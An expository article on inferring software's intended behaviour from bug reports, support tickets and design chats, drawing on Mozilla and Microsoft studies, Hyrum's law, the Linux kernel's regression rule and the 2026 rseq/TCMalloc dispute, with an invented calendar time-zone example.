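# Reconstructing Intended Behaviour from Past Complaints and Discussions

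## Bug trackers, support tickets and design chats as evidence of what people want

Most organisations that run software keep written bug reports, support tickets, customer reviews and the discussions in which developers decided how the software should work. Together, the documents about one system make up its *complaint record*. A system's *intended behaviour* is what it is supposed to do according to some person or group, as opposed to what it does. Reconstructing intended behaviour means inferring it from the complaint record. A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in how the system behaves, including people who are affected by it but never use it.

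People write in bug trackers, support tickets and design chats because they want something fixed, need help or are arguing with a colleague about a feature, and rarely to define a system. A later reader has to keep those purposes in mind.

### The records and who writes them

A *bug tracker*, or issue tracker, is a shared database of work to do on a piece of software. An *issue report* is a single entry in it, including the description, comments and recorded reason for closing it. Google defines an issue broadly, as a bug report, feature request, change request or process item that somebody wants to track. It classes an issue as a bug if the product doesn't do what it is supposed to, contradicts its documentation or otherwise behaves unexpectedly, and as a feature request if the product works as intended but could be better. The tracker requires a type for every new issue, so whoever files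 one usually has to take a position, knowingly or not, on what the product was meant to do.

A customer opens a *support ticket* to get help, and a support analyst works on it. Montgomery, Damian and colleagues (2020) studied this process at IBM in *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, with access to over 2.5 million tickets. Customers report bugs, request features and raise issues that come from misunderstanding the product. The analyst aims to resolve the issue and keep the customer happy, which can happen without any change to the software. When the software is at fault, the ticket commonly leads to a separate bug report, which holds different information.

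Staff often sort and rewrite customer feedback before it reaches the tracker. Li, Sihag and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Life Cycle of User Feedback*, interviewed 40 practitioners at 32 organisations. All 32 organisations took feedback by email, 25 through support channels, and eight from app reviews. Staff grouped similar complaints into themes, and once a theme looked large enough, a product team might write a tracker entry for it. An issue report may therefore contain one user's own words or an employee's summary of many messages.

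*Design discussions* are the messages that developers, designers and product managers exchange while deciding how something should work. They appear in chat channels, mailing lists and meeting notes, and often in issue reports. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, quote a Firefox developer who told angry users in the comments on a report that a disputed change was an experiment and nobody had made a final decision. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of 185 design rationales that earlier researchers drew from the logs of Jira, a widely used tracker. A design chat comes closest to a direct statement of intent, because its writers are choosing the behaviour instead of reacting to it. But it is casual, and its writers could assume that everyone present knew the context.

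### From filing to closure

An issue report begins when software does something a person did not expect. In Ko and Chilana's example, a link opens in a new window when the user wanted a new tab. The user searches the tracker of Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, for an existing report of the problem, finds none, and files a new one. Other people add comments and screenshots. A developer attaches a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, and somebody closes the report after review and a revision or two.

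WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle* gives the same sequence as a formal procedure for a browser engine. A new report starts as UNCONFIRMED. Someone with the right permission checks whether it describes a real problem in enough detail, and either closes it or marks it NEW. The owner of that part of the code reads it and, if satisfied, marks it ASSIGNED. A reviewer then approves or rejects each proposed patch, and the report becomes FIXED only when an approved patch enters the shared code. Typically the person who filed the report then tests the fix and marks it VERIFIED, and the report becomes CLOSED once a public release includes the change. The reporter has a formal role at the start and near the end, but the project decides whether the complaint describes a fault at all.

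A report's *resolution label* records why it was closed. The table compares the labels in Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* with Google's and with those in *Won't Fix or Postponed?*, a 2004 blog post by a member of Microsoft's C# programming environment team. The last column covers GitHub, which hosts the code of many projects. GitHub's *gh-issue-close* lists only three reasons for closing a report. The matches between labels are approximate.

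| Why the report closed | Mozilla | Google | Microsoft | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers changed the software | FIXED | Fixed | Fixed | completed |
| The behaviour is intended, or is no fault | INVALID | Won't fix (Intended behavior) | By Design | not planned |
| The fault is real but will stay, at least for now | WONTFIX | Won't fix (Infeasible) | Won't Fix, or Postponed | not planned |
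| Nobody could reproduce the problem | WORKSFORME | Won't fix (Not reproducible) | Not Repro | not planned |
| Somebody had already reported it | DUPLICATE | Duplicate | (not listed) | duplicate |

The labels in the second row matter most for finding intent, because a team can use them to declare that the software did what it was meant to do, but the same label can also mean other things. Chromium's *Life of a ChromeOS Bug* says that "Intended behavior" on a bug report means the team regards the behaviour as correct, while on a feature request it means only that the team will not build the feature. On GitHub, "not planned" covers both of those cases and several others, and choosing a reason is optional, as GitHub's *Closing an issue* explains. The Microsoft blogger sometimes marked a report Postponed to preserve useful design decisions it contained.

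Users also dispute decisions to close issues as intended behaviour. One person filed a new report on Google Issue Tracker asking the company to reopen such an issue, citing the many comments people had kept adding to it. Bug histories are also unreliable. Automated analysis of them yields "incomplete and often erroneous accounts" of how people coordinated a fix, according to *The Secret Life of Bugs*, a field study of bug fixing.

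### Why anyone would reconstruct intent

Requirements and design documents would be a simpler guide to what a system should do, but Sas and colleagues describe them as frequently missing, incomplete, obsolete or private. Documents written for machines also go out of date. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for *coding agents*, programs built on language models that edit and test code largely on their own. In the median file that named locations in the repository, between 9.5 and 22 per cent of those locations did not exist, depending on the counting method. A missing location does not necessarily make an instruction wrong, but it means the file no longer matches the code.

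Much of what the documents omit is in people's heads and can be lost when they leave. In *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal computer systems most in need of modernisation. They were 23 to 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. GAO added in a podcast that the staff who know how to maintain such systems have often retired. Six of the ten participants in *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, said knowledge of past failures disappeared as developers joined and left. One said that when a senior colleague left soon after she arrived, "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the carmaker Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace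 people with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

These gaps cause problems when an organisation replaces a system. Karper, Tamburri and colleagues (2026), in *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough*, worked with a multinational energy company that wanted to renew its ageing applications for checking and reporting emissions data. They interviewed stakeholders, held a workshop and wrote 105 requirements for the new system. They then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.90 on whether a requirement met a need, but only 0.45 on whether the existing systems already fulfilled it, a question on which no requirement received a unanimous answer. Some of that disagreement may have arisen because different countries ran different applications. Still, the study suggests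 that stakeholders, where available, can be asked what they want now, but that their memory is a poor guide to what the old system does.

A coding agent has the same difficulty and no colleague to ask. In a paper that also presents the author's own tool for the problem, Gholinejad argues that a change to a program is correct only relative to an intent, and that much of the intent is in neither the code nor the tests. For example, the code may limit how many times a program retries a failed request, with no record of the reason. In *Reversa*, Macedo and Costa (2026) built a set of agents to recover such knowledge from old programs and tested them on moving a cash-machine program from COBOL, which dates from 1959, to the modern language Go. The agents produced 517 claims about the program, each with a confidence rating, flagged 10 gaps for a person to fill and wrote 53 scenarios in which the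 new program should match the old. Macedo and Costa did not complete the comparison, and even a perfect match would have shown only that the new program behaves like the old one, including any faults.

Code determines what a system does but, as Sas and colleagues note, not a unique specification or intent. This is the basic limit on using it as the source. They had a language model write three documents for existing software, covering its intent, requirements and architecture, from project files and a map of the code's internal dependencies. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 software libraries using either the statement of intent alone or all three documents. The extra documents brought the structure of the rebuilt code closer to the original but made no significant difference to its behaviour. Either way, the rebuilt libraries passed only about a third of the tests that the agent had not seen.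 A complaint record, unlike code, shows people objecting to what the system did.

### Requirements mining and value learning

A *requirement* states something the system must or must not do, and a *specification* is a set of requirements precise enough to check a system against. *Requirements mining* means extracting requirements from existing text, by hand or by machine. For years, programs mostly just sorted the text. They classified app reviews as bug reports, feature requests or usability problems, and estimated whether the writer was pleased or annoyed, but *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) notes that this rarely gave developers anything they could put straight into a work plan. Language models can also try to write the requirements. *From Reviews to Requirements* tests them on *user stories*, short sentences that state who wants what and why, and *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*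 (2025) tests smaller open models on both sorting feedback and drafting specifications. Researchers who work on online feedback in bulk also call their field CrowdRE (crowd-based requirements engineering).

*Value learning* is the inference of what people want from what they do, say or choose. It is studied mainly in AI research, where it is needed because nobody can write down in full what a capable machine should aim at. In one approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how a person behaves and searches for goals that would make the behaviour sensible. In another, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot and a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Any such method has to assume something about how wants lead to behaviour before it can infer wants from behaviour. On this view, filing a bug report is a choice. Somebody spent ten minutes on it when they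 could have ignored the problem, which is evidence of how much the problem mattered to them.

Complaints are relevant to both requirements mining and value learning. Requirements mining treats them as text to turn into statements engineers can build from, usually without a formal model of why the person wrote. Value learning has such models, but its usual data are choices and demonstrations, which are tidier than angry written complaints.

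### A calendar that moves meetings

In an invented example, a company runs a shared calendar. An organiser in London sets up a weekly meeting at 10:00, then moves to New York and changes the time zone in her settings. The calendar keeps the meeting at 10:00 on her clock, which is 15:00 for her colleagues in London. Nobody who built this part of the calendar still works at the company, and no design document survives.

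The complaint record contains forty complaints from people whose meetings moved and three messages from people who rely on that behaviour. One of the three is from a consultant who travels constantly and wants her weekly call at ten in the morning wherever she is. In an old developers' chat, someone wrote "keep local time" without specifying whose. Thousands of other invitees have said nothing, and people who complain are seldom typical of people who don't. The company now wants a coding agent to rewrite the calendar, and the agent needs to know whether the meeting should move.

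To answer from the record alone, one has to accept an argument with six premises:

1. There is an intent to recover: some person or group had, or has, a view of what the system is supposed to do in this situation.
2. The record preserves that intent well enough to tell it apart from the alternatives.
3. The people who spoke represent the rest, or it is possible to correct for the difference.
4. A reader, human or machine, can turn the text into requirements.
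5. It is possible to infer people's preferences from their complaints.
6. Where people want conflicting things, there is an acceptable way to combine their wants into one specification.

The complaint record can show what the system is supposed to do. For the calendar, the forty-three messages and three words of chat would have to yield a rule the agent could test its code against, such as "a recurring meeting stays in the time zone in which the organiser created it", and a decision about what happens to the consultant's ten o'clock call.

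## Whose expectations a complaint expresses

Most systems have several intents, although the first of the six premises assumes there is a single intent to recover. The people who designed a feature, paid for it, use it or live with its effects can each have their own view of what it should do. Those views seldom conflict in everyday use, but complaints often come from the situations where they do.

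### Six senses of "supposed to"

The calendar's designers left one remark, "keep local time", which may have had nothing to do with travel. A developer could have written it about daylight saving, meaning that a ten o'clock meeting should still begin at ten after the clocks change. In that case, the designers' intention does not cover an organiser who moves to New York.

A written description of software can differ from what its designers intended. Suppose an old help page reads "Meetings follow the organiser's time zone". According to that sentence, the calendar works correctly and all forty complaints are mistaken. But a technical writer may have based the sentence on what the software did, in which case it isn't independent evidence of what anyone wanted.

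An employer usually pays for an office calendar, and may have ordered behaviour that differs from what its users expect. For example, its administrator might have asked, in a contract that none of the people complaining has read, for every meeting to follow head-office time.

The invitees in London expect a meeting at ten to stay at ten, perhaps because other calendars work that way. The consultant may never have expected her weekly call to move with her time zone when she travelled, but she noticed that it did and arranged her work around it. An expectation is a belief about what software will or should do. Reliance is a practice that a change to the software would break, and people can come to rely on behaviour that nobody planned.

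Some people depend on the calendar without ever opening it. If the London office books an interpreter for ten o'clock and the meeting moves to three, she arrives to an empty room. She has no account and no way to file a ticket. She may not care which time zone the calendar follows, as long as it never moves a meeting without warning. Users arguing about time zones could easily leave that requirement out.

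A coding agent told to restore "the intended behaviour" would write a different program depending on which of these people's expectations it followed. An expectation that conflicts with the design isn't necessarily wrong, though developers may be tempted to treat it as a misunderstanding. The software writer Peter Hilton gives the example of a screen that lists customers in what looks like random order. The program sorts them by the date they were added, which the screen doesn't display, but the user expected them to be sorted by city. Hilton counts this as a design bug, even though the program does what its code specifies.

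### Seven sources of expectation in Mozilla's reports

Chilana, Ko and Wobbrock (2010), in *Understanding Expressions of Unwanted Behaviors in Open Bug Reporting*, asked which person or group, according to each Mozilla bug report, would regard the behaviour as defective. They called this the source of expectation. According to Ko and Chilana, the researchers first read 50 reports without a predefined scheme, then worked through three samples of 100 until they had a stable list of seven categories.

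| Source of expectation | What the reporter appeals to | A Mozilla report of this type, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime logic | The program crashed, hung, gave an error or reached an invalid state | Alarming deadlock errors appear when the browser closes |
| Specifications | A functional requirement that the application's developers had agreed on | The code that divides width among table columns uses a function in the wrong place |
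| Standards | A specification shared across the industry | The browser ignores an attribute that the HTML 4.0 standard defines |
| The individual reporter | The reporter's own view of what the system should do | Sorting bookmarks by name closes the menu every time |
| The community | The reporter's belief about what a typical user expects | The tab bar should be visible by default, so that new users learn that tabs exist |
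| Similar products (the researchers' term is "genre") | The behaviour of a comparable application | Firefox lets a slideshow run wider than the window, and Internet Explorer does not |
| Prior behaviour | What earlier versions did | The latest version imports one certificate from each file, where it used to import them all |

Ko and Chilana treat runtime logic, specifications and standards as developers' intents and the other four categories as users' expectations. Crashes are the easiest to interpret because almost nobody wants one, but for the same reason they reveal little about what the program should have done. Prior behaviour comes closest to reliance. No category covers paying customers, which makes sense for a free browser, although one furious commenter argued that people had donated money and were owed a fix. There is also no category for people who are affected but are not users.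 One reporter wrote on behalf of members of large choral groups, who saved rehearsal recordings from websites the reporter was building, but those singers used browsers too.

The researchers then classified 1,000 reports by people outside Mozilla's development team according to the most prominent expectation each report cited. Independent coders agreed about 75 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates the reliability of the coding because some agreement would arise by chance. According to Chilana and colleagues, most reports cited personal expectations, specifications or the community. If those three categories had been equally common and had covered every report, coders guessing at random would have agreed on a third of the reports, and 75 per cent agreement would correspond to only about 0.6 on a chance-corrected scale such as Krippendorff's alpha.

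Much of the difficulty comes from the complaints themselves, which may not show what the user's expectations are based on. Someone who writes "my meeting moved and it shouldn't have" may be comparing the calendar with a rival product, last year's version or common sense, and may not know which.

Ko and Chilana found that the source of the expectation was associated with what happened to the report (χ²(7) = 35.8, p < .001). Reports that appealed to similar products or to the reporter's own view were the least likely to lead to a fix, and reports that appealed to the community did better than those based on the reporter's own view. The association is modest, however. The same figures give a Cramér's V of about 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a complete one. Most reports in this group did not lead to a fix, whatever they appealed to, and the overall rate for such contributors was only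 13 per cent.

One explanation is that developers take an appeal to the community as better evidence of what the browser ought to do. Mozilla's refusals fit this explanation. Ko and Chilana read 100 reports that the project had closed as WONTFIX, and in about half of them someone explained that the requested feature would not be broadly useful to "regular" users. But reporters chose their own wording, and those who wrote about typical users may have been reporting different kinds of problem or had more practice at writing reports, so rewording a personal complaint as a public one might have changed nothing.

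A complaint that claims to speak for the community is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is one person's guess about what everyone else expects. Repeated complaints are harder to dismiss. Ko and Chilana found that when several people filed the same complaint, it sometimes led to a fix, whatever source they cited for their expectations.

Treating the expectations in reports marked FIXED as the intended behaviour introduces a bias, because it recovers the expectations that developers chose to accept. In Mozilla's case, that means fewer of the personal ones. This would be a reasonable way to learn what the project's developers wanted the browser to be, but not what its users wanted.

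### When users depend on an accident

A complaint about prior behaviour may concern something that no designer chose. *Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including those not promised in its documentation. The interface is usually an API, the set of functions through which one program uses another.

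The book *Software Engineering at Google* explains Hyrum's Law with hash tables, which store items for quick retrieval and usually don't guarantee the order in which they return them. The order may still stay the same for years, and programmers write code that works only in that order. When someone improves the hash table, the order changes and the code fails. Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose so that nobody can depend on it, but the book reports that some code then uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers. Making the order regular again would break that code. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) lists similar cases in compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. They include the order in which a sorting function leaves items that compare as equal, and the exact position of data within a file.

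Hyrum's law is a generalisation about what users do, and does not by itself imply that anyone has to preserve the behaviour they depend on. But the first rule for developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is not to cause regressions. The kernel's documentation for users defines a *regression* as something that ran fine with one version of the kernel and works worse or not at all with a newer one built with a similar configuration. When a change causes a regression, developers have to repair the damage or withdraw the change.

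The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* collects statements about the rule by Linus Torvalds, who founded the project and still leads it. He gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that people should be able to install a new kernel without worrying that something will stop working. The second is that in earlier years, fixes to how machines went to sleep and woke up would repair one machine and break another, so the kernel never became reliable.

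Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether the old behaviour was documented or whether it was a bug. Torvalds wrote in 2023 that a kernel bug becomes a feature "pretty much by definition" once other programs depend on it. In 2019 he withdrew a change that had no fault in it. The change made the kernel read and write data so much more efficiently that it exposed a bug in an unrelated area, and one user's upgrade failed.

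A change in kernel behaviour counts as a regression when users notice it. "Users complaining is the only real line in the end", Torvalds wrote in January 2026. He treats a failing automated test as a serious warning that users may soon have trouble, but not as a regression in itself, and developers may change anything if no real user is affected. In most projects, a complaint is evidence, good or bad, of what the software was already supposed to do, but in the kernel it can also oblige developers to keep accidental behaviour that they were, in practice, free to change before anyone complained.

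Torvalds allows exceptions to the rule. He accepts breakage when a serious security hole leaves no alternative, or when the hardware is decades old and nobody runs modern kernels on it. When only one or two people are affected, developers can sometimes help them change how they work. If a complaint comes a year or more after the change and most people have come to rely on the new behaviour, that behaviour stays. The developers' obligations therefore depend partly on who complained first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaints merely reveal an existing intent.

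### A dispute over one field of memory

In April 2026 this rule led kernel developers to argue about whether intent matters at all. The argument concerned *restartable sequences*, or rseq, a feature that lets a program work quickly on data belonging to one processor and start again if the kernel interrupts it. The kernel shares a small block of memory with each program that uses rseq. One field in the block holds the processor's number, and the documentation allowed programs to read that field but not write to it.

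Early versions of the kernel rewrote the field almost every time they returned control to a program, even when the number had not changed. TCMalloc, Google's memory-management library, used this by storing its own data in the field and checking later whether it was still there. If the data was gone, the kernel had taken control in the meantime. This worked, but it prevented any other library in the same program from using the field for its proper purpose.

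The constant rewriting also reduced some programs' performance by up to 15 per cent once glibc, a widely used standard library, adopted the feature. Version 6.19 of the kernel stopped the unnecessary rewriting. *Restartable sequences, TCMalloc, and Hyrum's Law*, an article on the news site LWN, reports that the new version kept to the documented interface in all respects, but TCMalloc stopped working with it.

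Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, set out three options, and Kennelly (2026), in *[REGRESSION] rseq* replied for the TCMalloc side. The developers could make the kernel rewrite the field at one particular moment and hope that this was enough for TCMalloc. They could return to the old behaviour and make everyone slower. Or they could declare that there was no regression, because the documented guarantee was intact and a debugging mode had enforced the read-only rule "since day one". Gleixner preferred the third option. Kennelly questioned the history, since TCMalloc had used the trick since September 2023 and he thought the debugging checks dated from December 2024. They disagreed about when the kernel had begun to enforce the rule, even though the project keeps a public record of every change.

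Torvalds (2026), in *[REGRESSION] rseq*, rejected the third option. He argued that ordinary users never switch on the debugging mode, so it had no bearing on the kernel's guarantee to them, which covered only "what people actually see and use". Weimer (2026) argued in the same thread that the feature's designers had meant several libraries to share it within one program, and that TCMalloc made this impossible. Torvalds answered that intention was "immaterial" and that any intent the kernel does not check for is "only wishful thinking".

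The solution preserved the accidental behaviour for users who depended on it. Under the changes published on 28 April in *rseq* (Gleixner, 2026), programs that request the original 32-byte block get the old, slow behaviour. Programs that request a larger block get the fast version, and the kernel shuts down any program that writes to the read-only fields. Gleixner also added a table of guarantees to the kernel's documentation. It lists the needless rewriting as part of the older mode, with a note that developers can no longer change it because some users depend on it. In June, Stearn reported in *arm64/entry* (2026) that a released kernel with these repairs passed his project's tests on ordinary PC and server processors, though programs still crashed on ARM chips, which needed a separate fix.

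The current documentation describes the rewriting as guaranteed behaviour, but its original designers did not guarantee it. The guarantee was added in 2026 because a program broke and somebody complained.

### The case against a duty to preserve accidents

Gleixner agreed in general that observed behaviour matters, but he objected to the precedent that a single program misusing a shared interface can "own" it forever and force everyone else to give way. Torvalds replied that this had always been the rule, not a new precedent, and that the kernel was at fault for failing to check. But Gleixner had a point about the harm to other users. Older versions of glibc also request the 32-byte block, so the decision leaves their users with slower programs and no access to newer features, even though those versions had not broken any rule. Gleixner called the decision technically correct but "fundamentally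 flawed" for the wider open-source community.

The developers of the Go programming language adopted the opposite policy. In their compatibility promise, they warn that programs relying on unspecified behaviour may break in future releases, and they reserve the right to fix bugs even when programs depend on them. When the first full version of Go changed the order in which programs visit the items in a map (Go's name for a hash table), the developers wrote in the release notes that relying on the old order "was already incorrect". They had found a few loops in Go's own standard code that relied on it. Under such a policy, people who complain about losing accidental behaviour are reporting their own mistake.

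Feathers makes the general argument for this position in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*. An interface should come with a contract that describes what users may expect, and developers should be free to change everything else. Otherwise users "can force unwanted backward compatibility on you" just by complaining, and the software becomes harder to improve. He sees compatibility as a choice. Microsoft kept old programs running on Windows for decades to hold on to its market share, while Apple under Steve Jobs at one point dropped compatibility altogether and started over.

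The contract view is fairer to people who followed the rules, and it gives developers a clear answer as long as a contract exists and users had a realistic chance of knowing its terms. Organisations that need to reconstruct intent from complaints often have no such contract. If the calendar had never had a help page, nothing in writing would make the consultant's habit improper, and the rule that "undocumented behaviour creates no duty" would release the company from every duty, including the duty to keep meetings at the agreed time.

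The Linux rule also gives an odd result here. The calendar has always moved meetings when the organiser changes time zone, so nothing has regressed for the forty people who object. A rewrite that stopped moving their meetings would break the consultant's working arrangement. Applied strictly, the rule preserves the behaviour for the three people who rely on it, even though forty hate it. This is because the rule is meant to let people upgrade safely, not to show what most users want.

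Both camps favour preventing accidental reliance. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* recommends shuffling the order of a hash table each time a program runs. Otherwise people will depend on the order whatever the documentation says, and blaming them solves nothing. Torvalds similarly notes that newer parts of the kernel reject any input they do not yet use, so that developers can give it a meaning later. These measures work for new software but come too late for a calendar that has been running for years.

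### Whether intent is found or decided

In the rseq dispute, Weimer described the designers' purpose and Torvalds did not contradict him, but they disagreed about whether anyone should have to follow that purpose. The phrase "intended behaviour" therefore combines two questions that have to be separated. One is what certain people had in mind at some time in the past, which is a matter of fact. The other is which of those people's views should determine how the software behaves now, which somebody has to decide.

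Even the factual question is difficult when the people form a group. Lawyers have long argued about it, because courts often interpret an unclear statute by asking what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that this question has no answer and that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Individual legislators have intentions, but they vote for the same bill for different reasons, some of them incompatible. Looking for the majority's intention doesn't solve the problem, because majority preferences can be inconsistent and the result may depend on the order of the votes.

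The argument extends fairly easily to software. Suppose three developers approved the calendar's time-zone code. One wanted reminders to appear at a sensible hour, one wanted to store a single time zone for each person because it was simpler, and one was in a hurry and trusted the others. They produced one program but had no shared view of how it should treat organisers who travel.

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins defends group intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He argues that a legislature's intention is the plan set out in the bill, which the members know they are jointly adopting when they vote, rather than a sum or average of their private motives. The philosopher Michael Bratman had already given a more general account of shared intention. In his account, two people can intend to paint a house together if each intends that they do it, through plans that fit together,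 and both know this about each other. They can have different reasons, and they can begin before they have settled every detail.

This reply seems to answer the claim that groups have no intentions at all. It is stronger for many software teams than for a legislature, because a team is small, its members talk daily, and often one person has the authority to settle a disagreement, as Torvalds did. When someone in a design chat proposes a behaviour, others object and the proposer revises it, the chat is fairly direct evidence of a plan the group adopted together.

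But a shared plan covers only what the people making it worked out together. Two friends who agree to paint a house without discussing the colour share an intention to paint it, but not to paint it any particular colour. "Keep local time" may be a plan of this sort. If the team was thinking about daylight saving and never considered organisers who move abroad, it had no intention about that case, and reading more of its messages will not uncover one.

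Someone interpreting the record could ask what the team would have said if the question had been raised. Sometimes the answer is clear. For example, no designer would have wanted a calendar to delete meetings when somebody flies to New York. In this case, the developers might well have disagreed, and their answer could depend on whether the person asking mentioned the London invitees or the consultant first. Appealing to the feature's purpose doesn't help much either. Meetings exist so that people can attend at the same moment, and they can do that whether the calendar keeps ten o'clock in London or moves everyone to three.

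The record still rules out some interpretations. Read literally, "keep local time" could mean that each participant should see the meeting at ten on their own clock, so people in London and New York would join five hours apart. The users who complained, on either side, all assumed that participants want to meet one another, which is enough to reject the literal reading. The company has to choose between the two remaining readings. If its coding agent writes "a recurring meeting stays in the time zone in which the organiser created it" and labels the rule as recovered intent, the agent has made that choice for the company and hidden it. A more accurate entry would record that forty users expected this behaviour, that three relied on the opposite, that the designers left no record of their view, and who at the company made the decision.

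## What the written record leaves out

A team can agree on what its software should do and write down only the outcome, or nothing at all. The second premise is that the complaint record contains enough information to distinguish the intended behaviour from the alternatives. One way to test this is to pick some bug reports, interview the people involved while they still remember what happened, and compare their accounts with the written record.

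### Ten bugs at Microsoft

Jorge Aranda and Gina Venolia ran this test at Microsoft for *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009). They studied ten closed bugs from three product divisions. Nine were picked at random from bugs closed within the previous two weeks, and a customer support engineer supplied the tenth because they wanted one that had come from a customer. For each bug, they worked backwards from its entry in the bug database, through people and documents, to the moment of discovery. They interviewed 26 people in all.

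They also kept four versions of each bug's history, adding a new kind of evidence each time. The table gives the number of events in each version. The last column adds up their counts for the ten bugs.

| Evidence used | Events in the customer's bug | Events in all ten bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of the database entry | 17 | 103 |
| The above, plus automated analysis of emails and other stored files | 78 | 315 |
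| The above, plus a person reading and connecting the documents | 149 | 519 |
| The above, plus interviews with the participants | 220 | 617 |

The customer's bug makes up more than a third of the final total, so the last column is not a reliable guide to the typical rate of loss. The errors were spread more evenly across the ten cases. Database entries were wrong or misleading in seven and incomplete in all ten. Even the full set of electronic documents lacked important details in nine. In one case, the team had resolved the bug before anyone created an entry for it. In that case and one other, people had found the correct diagnosis early, but their colleagues ignored it among many urgent emails.

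Aranda and Venolia then sent a survey to 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers, asking each about the last bug they had helped to close. Of the 110 who replied, 10 per cent said the resolution label was inaccurate. The account of the bug's root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26 per cent of cases, and the account of what people had done about the bug in 35 per cent. Because only 7 per cent of those surveyed replied, these figures are a rough guide at best, but they agree with the ten cases.

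The study was about how people coordinate their work, and many of the missing events, such as who emailed whom, are irrelevant to what the software was meant to do. Two of the ten bugs are relevant, because the teams closed them on the grounds that the software was behaving as it should.

### "By Design", with no design attached

The first of these reports came from a user who had trouble installing a beta version. Two days later the team closed it as By Design. The entry didn't link to a specification or any other description of the design. The team was holding a "bug bash", a concentrated hunt for bugs, and met every day to decide what to do with the bugs it found. It discussed most of them for a minute or less. Aranda and Venolia learned why the team had decided against a fix only by asking the people who had been there.

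Somebody reading the entry years later would learn that a user thought the behaviour was wrong and the team called it intended, but not why. The team may have relied on a written specification, a shared understanding, or a quick judgement that the installer was good enough for a beta. The reason matters because a rule in a specification also covers situations that the report doesn't mention, while a quick judgement about one installer may not apply to anything else.

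In the other case, Microsoft staff reported what looked like a fault in one of the company's own products, which they were using. The team closed the report as Won't Fix, the usual label for a real fault that will stay, when the right label was By Design. Anyone extracting requirements from this entry would conclude that the developers agreed with the complaint, when they had disagreed. Automated analysis of the entry found four of the five events, which made it one of the best-documented bugs in the study by that count. Programs trained on such labels to sort issue reports also reproduce the labelling mistakes.

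Aranda and Venolia found that questions beginning with "why" were probably the hardest to answer without the participants' help. Examples include why a tester filed a report when she suspected a false alarm, and why people stopped updating an entry for weeks after updating it minute by minute. Tracking software automatically records who changed a status and when, but it records a reason only if somebody types one. The people who could best explain the reason have the least need to, because their colleagues were in the same meeting. A sequence of events is also usually compatible with several reasons. The beta tester's report, for example, would have had much the same history whether the team was following a specification or hurrying through a list.

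### Fixes that nobody connected to the code

Where the reason is missing, the change that developers made in response to a complaint can partly replace it. If a user complains that a meeting moved, and the code change linked to the report keeps meetings where they were, the reader at least knows which behaviour the team chose. That link often depends on a developer typing the report's number into the message for a *commit*, a set of changes saved to the shared code. In the Microsoft survey, 23 per cent of the bugs fixed by changing code had no link from the report to the change.

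Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, looked for these links in open-source projects including the Eclipse programming environment, the Apache web server and the Gnome desktop. The share of fixed bugs with a link ranged from 8 per cent in OpenOffice to 55 per cent in Netbeans. Most of the missing links were absent because developers had never written the bug numbers down. The researchers read 1,500 commit messages that their search program had classed as unlinked and found only six links it had missed.

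Missing links would do limited harm if they were missing at random. For the severity of bugs, that would mean

P(severity | linked) = P(severity | fixed),

so that serious bugs were as common among the linked ones as among all those that developers had fixed. Bird and colleagues expected serious bugs to have more links, on the theory that people handle them with greater care, and found the opposite. In Apache, 63 per cent of fixed minor bugs had a link, against 15 per cent of "blockers", the bugs that stop people from using a function at all. Gnome and the researchers' own Eclipse data showed the same trend. Links were also more common on bugs closed by veterans. The median linked bug in that Eclipse data was closed by someone who had already closed 457 others, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. A reader who learned what Eclipse's developers wanted from the linked fixes alone would see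 too much of what experienced people did about small problems.

In a follow-up, *The Missing Links*, Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010) tried to establish what a complete set of links would look like. They had a core Apache developer go through all 493 commits from a six-week period and mark which ones had fixed bugs. The work required inside knowledge of the project, as well as comparing versions of the code and searching the bug database by hand. Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the ordinary data had "serious and consequential problems".

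Companies can also require developers to name an issue with every code change, as IBM did with the team that built its Jazz development tools. In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, Nguyen, Adams and Hassan found links for 82 per cent of that team's 13,367 fixed issues. The links were no longer biased by severity, but they were still biased towards experienced developers. The researchers also read 50 of the fixed issues that had no link. Half seemed to have been resolved as a side effect of other work, and in 14 per cent the comments didn't explain what had happened.

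Another 18 per cent involved changes outside the code, such as new wiki instructions for working around the problem. The team marked these reports Fixed after changing its advice but not the software, so the label doesn't prove that the developers had rejected the old behaviour.

### Decisions made somewhere else

Tracking software has improved since 2009, but people who work with it describe similar gaps. In *Smells Depend on the Context*, Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 companies, most of them in Germany. Eighteen complained of missing or inaccurate information in issue reports. Ten described information scattered across unconnected systems, and one of them spoke of "multiple sources of truth: Slack, Jira, etc." Twelve considered it a problem when people settled something in the comments without updating the report's official fields, and nobody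 in the study disputed this. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and did not aim for a representative sample, so the numbers show that these problems persist but are a poor guide to how common they are.

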